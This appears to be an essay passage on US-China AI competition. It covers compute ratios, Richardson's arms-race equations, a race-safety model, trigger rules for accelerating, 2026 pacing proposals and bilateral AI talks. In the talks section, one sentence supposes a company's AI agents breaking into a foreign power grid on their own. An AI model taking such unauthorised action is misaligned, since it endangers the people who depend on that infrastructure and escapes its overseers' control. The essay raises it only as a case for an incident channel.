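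R Street's historical cases are less convincing. It argues that the Washington Treaty put members that complied at a disadvantage when Japan withdrew, but Japan had to give two years' notice, and the other powers were free to build once the treaty ended. R Street's other case is the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972, which the Soviet Union secretly violated on a huge scale. That treaty had no inspections, and a laboratory is much easier to hide than a large data centre. The comparison will fit better if improved methods eventually make it possible to train a dangerous model on a few dozen chips.

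Anthropic argues that better algorithms make compute more effective but cannot replace it. If two countries use equally good methods, the one with five times the compute has five times the effective compute, however fast those methods improve. Discovering better methods also takes experiments, which need chips. It adds that executives at leading Chinese laboratories call the shortage of compute a major constraint. Those executives have no obvious reason to support an American competitor's argument, although they might want Washington to sell them more chips.

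Chinese companies have nonetheless stayed about seven months behind American ones with perhaps a fifth of the compute. This is partly because capability rises with the logarithm of compute in Ho and colleagues' equation, so a large ratio of compute produces only a modest difference in capability. Distillation also helps, as Anthropic itself insists. Compute therefore indicates reasonably well who can advance the frontier, but it is a poor guide to how far behind the followers will be.

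Compute sets a firmer limit on how many copies of a model a country can run. Barnett writes that training a leading model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips, while a cluster of a few chips can run one copy. If one copy is dangerous, perhaps because it can help design a biological weapon, the country's total computing power hardly matters. Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* estimates that frontier abilities become widely available in less than a year, in models that run on a personal computer. But an army, an economy or an automated research programme might need millions of copies, and a country with five times the chips can run five times as many copies of the same model.

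This bound also loosens. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* reports that the price of using a model of fixed capability has fallen by a factor of between 9 and 900 a year, depending on the test. Much of that fall comes from cheaper hardware, pricing decisions and extra spending on training. Without these, the remaining gain is close to the threefold rate for pretraining. Negotiators could allow for this by writing an annual reduction into the limit, but they would first have to agree whether to divide it by 3 or by 60.

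## Setting one's own pace by a rival's total

A government that has no agreement with its rival can base how fast it builds on an estimate of the rival's total effort. If the rival does the same, each side's estimate affects what the other builds next. The best-known mathematical model of this process is by Lewis Fry Richardson, a British meteorologist who began publishing on arms races in the 1930s.

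### Richardson's equations

Richardson, in *The Arms Race of 1909–13*, a letter to the journal *Nature* in 1938, used two equations:

dx/dt = ky − αx + g

dy/dt = lx − βy + h

Here *x* is one side's level of arming and *y* is the other's. The constant *k* measures how strongly the first side reacts to the second, and *α* measures how much the burden of its own arms holds it back. The constant *g* stands for grievances, which would make the first side arm even against an unarmed rival. The second equation has the same three parts for the other side.

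Suppose both sides have *α* = 1 and *g* = 20. Each side's arming settles at 40 if *k* is 0.5 and at 200 if *k* is 0.9. If *k* is 1.1, arming grows without limit because each side reacts to the other more strongly than cost restrains it.

States react to what they think the rival has, so errors in monitoring can change the outcome. If *k* is 0.9 but each side overestimates the other by a fifth, both behave as if *k* were 1.08, and a race that would have levelled off keeps growing.

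To test the model, Richardson added up the defence budgets of France, Russia, Germany and Austria-Hungary before the First World War. If both alliances react equally strongly and feel the cost equally, the two equations add up to

d(x + y)/dt = (k − α)(x + y) + g + h

Plotted against the combined budget, the yearly increase should therefore form a straight line. It very nearly does (figures in millions of pounds).

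| | Average combined budget | Actual increase | Increase on the fitted line |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1909 to 1910 | 202.0 | 5.6 | 5.2 |
| 1910 to 1911 | 209.9 | 10.1 | 10.9 |
| 1911 to 1912 | 226.8 | 23.8 | 23.3 |
| 1912 to 1913 | 263.9 | 50.3 | 50.4 |

The slope is about 0.73 a year. According to Futility Closet's *The Tipping Point* (2016), Richardson was "incredulous" at how well the line fit, but could find no mistake. He thought it showed that foreign politics at the time had a "rather machine-like quality". The line reaches zero at a combined budget of about £194 million. Below that, in the model, both alliances disarm. Richardson interpreted this figure as the military spending that goodwill between the alliances could offset. He had already redefined *x* from preparedness for war to threats minus co-operation, counting trade, travel and correspondence as co-operation.

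That change points to a weakness that Smith describes in *The Influence of the Richardson Arms Race Model*. Richardson never specified what the variables measure. This let economists and political scientists apply the model to many situations, but nobody can test it without first deciding what to count. Counting budgets, warheads or chips could give different results for the same two countries.

### What the combined budget hides

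Four points on a line are weak evidence for a formula with two adjustable numbers. More seriously, the combined budget cannot show who was reacting to whom. If each alliance had ignored the other and raised its own budget in proportion to its size, the total would have followed the same kind of line.

Separating the alliances gives a better test (again in millions of pounds).

| | 1909 | 1910 | 1911 | 1912 | 1913 |
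|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| France and Russia | 115.3 | 119.4 | 127.8 | 145.0 | 166.7 |
| Germany and Austria-Hungary | 83.9 | 85.4 | 87.1 | 93.7 | 122.3 |
| Gap | 31.4 | 34.0 | 40.7 | 51.3 | 44.4 |

If both sides react equally, the gap should move towards a fixed size in smaller and smaller steps. Instead, it widened by 2.6, then 6.7, then 10.6, and then shrank by 6.9. Giving each alliance its own constants might improve the fit, but the model would then have six adjustable numbers to explain eight yearly changes.

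Germany's own budget is even harder to explain as a simple reaction to its rivals' spending. Between 1909 and 1911 France and Russia raised their spending by 11 per cent, while Germany's fell slightly, from 63.1 to 62.5 million. German spending then jumped by 40 per cent in 1913. The table also leaves out Britain, Germany's rival in the battleship race at the time. Military Strategy Magazine argues that the great powers' strategies led them to arm before 1914, and that the race was more a result of their choices than a cause of them.

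Later cases fit the model no better. The Kennedy administration settled on 1,000 Minuteman missiles after learning that there was no missile gap, and NATO set its 1977 spending target when Soviet weapons purchases had almost stopped growing. States do respond to rivals, as Britain did in 1909, but they often respond late, to a wrong estimate, or for reasons of their own. A government that sets its pace by a rival's total should therefore not assume that the rival will slow down when it does.

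### Restraint without a treaty

Rivals can sometimes restrain each other without a signed agreement. Downs and Rocke, in *Tacit Bargaining, Arms Races, and Arms Control* (1990), study tacit bargaining, in which states try to influence each other's arming through what they build or refrain from building. They pay particular attention to imperfect information. A state may hold back without its rival noticing, or the rival may mistakenly believe that a build-up is happening. Russia's promise to stay within the New START limits as long as the United States does is close to tacit bargaining, and it also suffers from imperfect information, because satellites cannot count the warheads inside a missile.

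In an invented example, two states each hold back in any year if the other appeared to hold back the year before, but each has a 10 per cent chance of misreading the other. One mistake makes the misled state build, its rival responds the next year, and they keep retaliating in turn until another mistake happens to break the cycle. In the long run, each state holds back only half the time. Better intelligence delays the breakdown but does not change this average unless it removes mistakes altogether.

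Waiting for two bad years in a row before building would help, because the chance that both readings are mistaken is 1 per cent, compared with 10 per cent for a single reading. But a rival that is in fact building would get an extra year's head start, which may be too much when weapons are quick to make.

Better information may also have little to do with whether rivals seek restraint in the first place. *To Arms Control or Not* (2010) compares the naval rivalry between Britain and France in the nineteenth century, in which the two governments never negotiated limits, with the nuclear rivalry between the United States and the Soviet Union, in which they negotiated for decades. It considers three possible explanations:

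- whether the rivals used a standard for comparing their forces, such as Britain's two-power standard;
- whether they used national intelligence to reduce uncertainty about each other;
- whether they linked the arms competition to their wider diplomatic relationship.

Only the third accounted for much of the difference. The naval rivalry was largely separate from the rest of British and French diplomacy, whereas arms talks were central to relations between Washington and Moscow.

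The finding is plausible but rests on two cases chosen because they differed so much. They also differed in many other ways, above all because only one involved nuclear weapons. The study explains why governments try to negotiate, but not what they need to keep an agreement. SALT I would hardly have been possible without satellites, even if diplomacy led the two sides to negotiate. The study also leaves informal restraint, the kind that matters most to a state setting its own pace, for later research.

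### When knowing the lead adds to the danger

A state that learns how far ahead it is may relax if its lead is large or cut corners if the race is close. *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) models this choice for a powerful and dangerous new technology, such as advanced AI or a biological weapon.

Each state *i* has a research capability *x* and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 and 1. Safety slows it down, so its performance is *k* = *x* − *s*. (This *k* is not Richardson's.) The chance that state 1 wins is

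e^(mk₁) / (e^(mk₁) + e^(mk₂))

The number *m*, the decisiveness of the race, measures how much a small advantage in performance improves the odds of winning. With an advantage of 0.2, a state wins 55 per cent of the time if *m* is 1 and 88 per cent if *m* is 10. The winner then uses the technology, which works safely with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster for everyone. Winning safely is worth 1, disaster is worth 0, and a rival's safe victory is worth between 0 and 1, depending on how hostile the two states are.

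The table shows the results for *m* = 10 and two states so hostile that each considers the other's victory as bad as a disaster. Each state knows the other's capability.

| Leader's advantage in capability | Leader's safety | Follower's safety | Leader's chance of winning | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.20 | 0.20 | 50% | 80% |
| 0.38 | 0.40 | 0.13 | 75% | 67% |
| 1.11 | 1.00 | 0.11 | 90% | 9% |

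A large known lead makes the race much safer, because the leader can be careful and still stay ahead. Two equal states take huge risks, but when *m* is only 2, they choose full safety because cutting corners would barely improve their odds.

Emery-Xu and colleagues find that, averaged over all possible pairs of rivals, public knowledge of capabilities is less risky than private knowledge unless the race is highly decisive. They also mention the American atomic bomb project, which went ahead partly because its scientists did not know how little progress Germany had made. Einstein later said he would have done nothing for the bomb if he had known Germany would fail.

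Nobody knows how decisive a race for advanced AI would be, and the model treats capability as a fixed number that one side can disclose. But the model gives a reason to be careful about publishing totals. Proof that the United States had ten times China's computing power would probably calm American officials, while proof that the two countries were level might alarm officials in both.

### A trigger at 5 to 1

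Suppose the American government decides to speed up its AI programme if its estimated lead over China in computing power falls to 5 to 1. The standard error of the estimate is a factor of two, so about two estimates in three lie between half and double the true ratio. If the true lead is 10 to 1, an estimate of 5 to 1 is one standard error too low, so there is a 16 per cent chance that the estimate is 5 to 1 or lower and the government speeds up. If the true lead has fallen to 2.5 to 1, there is a 16 per cent chance that the estimate is still above 5 to 1 and the government does not speed up.

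Checking more often catches real changes sooner but also produces more false alarms. The last column assumes four checks a year with independent errors.

| True lead | Chance that one check sets off the rule | Chance that at least one of four does |
|---|---|---|
| 20 to 1 | 2% | 9% |
| 10 to 1 | 16% | 50% |
| 5 to 1 | 50% | 94% |
| 2.5 to 1 | 84% | over 99% |

A government with a tenfold lead would thus have an even chance of speeding up within a year for no reason. It could instead wait for two low estimates in a row before speeding up. The chance of a false alarm within four checks would drop to about 7 per cent, while the chance of noticing a real fall in the lead to 2.5 to 1 would still be about 93 per cent. This would delay its response by at least one check.

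A single alarm is weaker evidence of a shrinking lead than it seems. If officials initially put the chance of a 10 to 1 lead at 90 per cent and the chance of a 2.5 to 1 lead at 10 per cent, then after one alarm the chance that the lead has fallen to 2.5 to 1 is only 37 per cent.

Suppose instead that the whole error is a persistent bias, because analysts make the same wrong assumption about smuggling every time. All four checks then give the same result, so the chance of a false alarm during the year stays at 16 per cent instead of rising to 50. But the later checks add no information, so averaging the four estimates also leaves the chance at 16 per cent, whereas it would fall to about 2 per cent if the errors were independent. Requiring two low estimates in a row would not help either.

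Estimates of Chinese computing power probably suffer more from persistent bias than from random error. ChinaTalk's April 2026 figures put the American lead at 16 to 1 if only Chinese-made chips count as China's, and at 5 to 1 if smuggled, imported and rented chips count too. The rule would be far from triggering at 16 to 1 but would already have triggered at 5 to 1, so officials would have to decide which chips to count before they chose a threshold. They could also watch for a fall in the ratio instead of a particular level, since a constant bias cancels out of a trend. However, the CIA's late discovery of the Soviet slowdown shows that biases do not always stay constant.

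A government could respond in stages. As Britain did with its four conditional battleships, it could keep collecting evidence until the last date when an order would still be useful. Since a data centre needs its chips last, the government could approve sites and power connections after a first alarm and buy chips only after later ones. This would limit the money wasted by a mistake, but it would do less to reassure China, which might see the new sites and react before Washington discovered its error.

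### How much time a tenfold lead buys

A threshold such as 5 to 1 makes sense only if the ratio says something about time. *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* equates a tenfold lead in computing power with one to two years, or half to one full generation of models, without showing how it gets there. A simple calculation can reproduce the figure. If the follower's effective compute grows by a factor *G* each year, it needs

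T = ln R / ln G

years to make up a lead of *R* to 1. The growth rate of tenfold a year in *From AGI to ASI* gives exactly one year for a tenfold lead. A rate of about threefold gives two. The bottom row of the table combines Ho and colleagues' sixfold yearly gain in efficiency with the 2.5-fold growth in the world's new computing capacity.

| Yearly growth in effective compute | 10 to 1 | 5 to 1 | 2 to 1 |
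|---|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 25 months | 18 months | 8 months |
| 10 times | 12 months | 8 months | 4 months |
| 15 times | 10 months | 7 months | 3 months |

It is therefore reasonable to convert a tenfold lead into one to two years if growth is between three and ten times a year, but more recent estimates of efficiency suggest less than a year. The lead is also nearer to 5 to 1 when rented chips are counted, and for that ratio the bottom row gives seven months. This matches Epoch AI's estimate of how far Chinese models have trailed American ones, but the match is partly luck, because no company trains a model on a whole country's chips, and followers save time by copying methods and distilling stronger models, which the formula leaves out.

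The essay's main use of the conversion holds despite these doubts. It estimates that the safety laws under discussion in America would add 1 to 2 per cent to the cost of training, reducing a tenfold lead to about 9.8-fold. By the formula, that shortens the lead by three to seven days. Chip exports matter far more. The essay relies on projections by the Institute for Progress, in which the United States adds 31 times as much new computing power as China in 2026 without smuggling, about 10 times as much with it, and about twice as much if Washington allows sales of better chips. If these ratios lasted long enough to hold for each country's total computing power, then at tenfold annual growth an 18-month lead would shrink to 12 months with smuggling and to about four with sales of better chips.

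The ratio of chips is least useful for deciding whether to pause. If American companies stopped training new models for three months while Chinese companies continued, a lead of seven months would fall to about four. The pause would not change the ratio, because both countries would keep installing chips. A government deciding how long it can slow down should start with the measured gap between models and use the chip count to judge whether that gap is likely to last.

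### The 2026 proposals to pace AI

In July 2026 more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies signed a letter asking the American government to support international work on tools to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". According to the Institute for Progress, the letter is based on the claims that companies are close to fully automating AI research, that doing so would be dangerous, and that having the option to slow down is a good way to reduce the danger. The letter does not specify what would determine the pace.

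The Indian news agency ANI reported in September 2026 that Dario Amodei of Anthropic, in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the pace of progress across the industry, and cooperating globally. Anthropic committed to the outside evaluators without waiting for others. Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed that companies should pace the frontier and promised to match that commitment. The evaluators could report what companies are doing with unreleased models, which counting chips cannot reveal. Both men's companies would benefit if slower rivals had to follow the same rules, though neither man has asked for a pace that favours his own company.

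The Institute for Progress thinks "pacing" is too vague and suggests a conditional rule. The government would first specify which kinds of automated AI research are likely to pose severe risks and set thresholds for them. If a company crossed a threshold, the government would encourage it to move computing power and staff to other work, such as safety research, defences against misuse, or wider use of existing models. AI could still improve much faster than it does now. The institute is worried about jumps as large as the one Anthropic's Mythos made in hacking ability happening every week or day.

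This trigger depends on domestic risk, so it would go off at the same point whether China had a fifth of America's computing power or a fiftieth. It has a clear advantage over a 5 to 1 rule because the government could require American companies to provide the necessary information. The institute wants a budget of at least $84 million a year for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the federal body that would advise on these risks. But the institute has not proposed thresholds, and a test for dangerous acceleration can also be wrong. Ho and colleagues' simulations produced frequent false alarms.

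China's total still matters in the institute's plan, but in a different role. The institute recommends that intelligence agencies develop ways to monitor other countries' computing power without their help, and that the government track where American chips go. It also wants stricter export controls to extend the American lead and give the United States more time to manage the risks.

The United States could decide whether to slow down alone by comparing its lead over China with the delay that safety work requires. Suppose a company crosses a risk threshold and needs three months to make its systems safe. With a lead of seven months, the United States could slow down alone and still be ahead. If the lead were only two months, it would have to choose between accepting the risk, falling behind, and reaching an agreement with China. A rough estimate of the lead is enough for this decision unless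 the lead and the delay are nearly equal.

Using export controls to gain this time could have opposing effects. In Emery-Xu and colleagues' model, a wider lead makes the leader more careful, which supports the institute's view. In Richardson's model, China would respond to a growing gap by trying harder to close it, and Chinese officials have good reason to see the controls as hostile.

### The talks between Washington and Beijing

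The United States and China held official talks on AI risks in September 2026. Curi and Caputo (2026) reported in *Scoop* on 16 September that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent was open to discussing shared risks. The talks took place days later during a round of economic and trade consultations, according to China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026). Bessent led the American side and Vice-Premier He Lifeng led the Chinese side.

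President Xi then made a state visit to Washington. Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) announced a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for communicating about incidents. The American account was similar, except that CBS News reported the White House as saying the leaders had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence".

The channel could prevent a dangerous misunderstanding if, for example, an American company's AI agents broke into a Chinese power grid on their own. How well it works will depend on details that neither government has published. In The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, the investor Stephen Wu asks whether the text defines an "incident" and who answers at each end.

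The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that on 10 November Bessent said the two countries would keep competing but had to work together to reduce risks. He expected them to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. Six days later the United States restricted remote access to advanced chips, and China's foreign and commerce ministries objected. Xi nevertheless told President Trump in Shenzhen on 19 November that the two countries should coordinate against AI safety risks and keep AI under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026).

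The most concrete outcome of that meeting was the understanding that people should take part in military decisions involving AI. Bessent described it on television the next day, but VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that it appears in no written statement from the talks. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* points out that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance. Nor has either explained which operations are important enough to be covered. It is also much harder for outsiders to tell whether a person approved a strike than to observe a missile silo or a data centre.

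Neither side has offered to slow down. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports Bessent as saying that American laboratories had to keep their lead because it was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models. He thought China was probably many years behind in making its own chips. Trump said in Shenzhen that "we have to watch it", but he opposes "any form of globalist regulation". China wants access to chips, and it objects to the controls that Washington regards as the basis of the American lead.

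Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution thinks Trump's confidence in America's lead in AI gives him more freedom to approve talks. This fits the idea that a large known lead lowers tension, but it also suggests talks could suffer if estimates of the lead fell. Chan considers an arms control treaty for AI very unlikely for the foreseeable future.

The talks do have the diplomatic linkage that *To Arms Control or Not* found in the Soviet-American case. The same officials handle AI and trade, and a tariff truce runs until 10 January 2027, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. Linkage gives both governments a reason to keep talking after a quarrel over chips, but it also means a collapse of the truce could end the AI talks. The next round was due on 27 November, according to *中美人工智慧對話 登場* in the Taiwanese newspaper United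 Daily News. Trump and Xi expected to meet again in Miami in mid-December.

The announced topics do not include exchanging figures on chips or computing power, so each government will go on estimating the other's total by itself. The incident channel could reduce false alarms if officials also used it to ask about a sudden rise in chip purchases or a new data centre, but neither government has publicly said it would serve that purpose.
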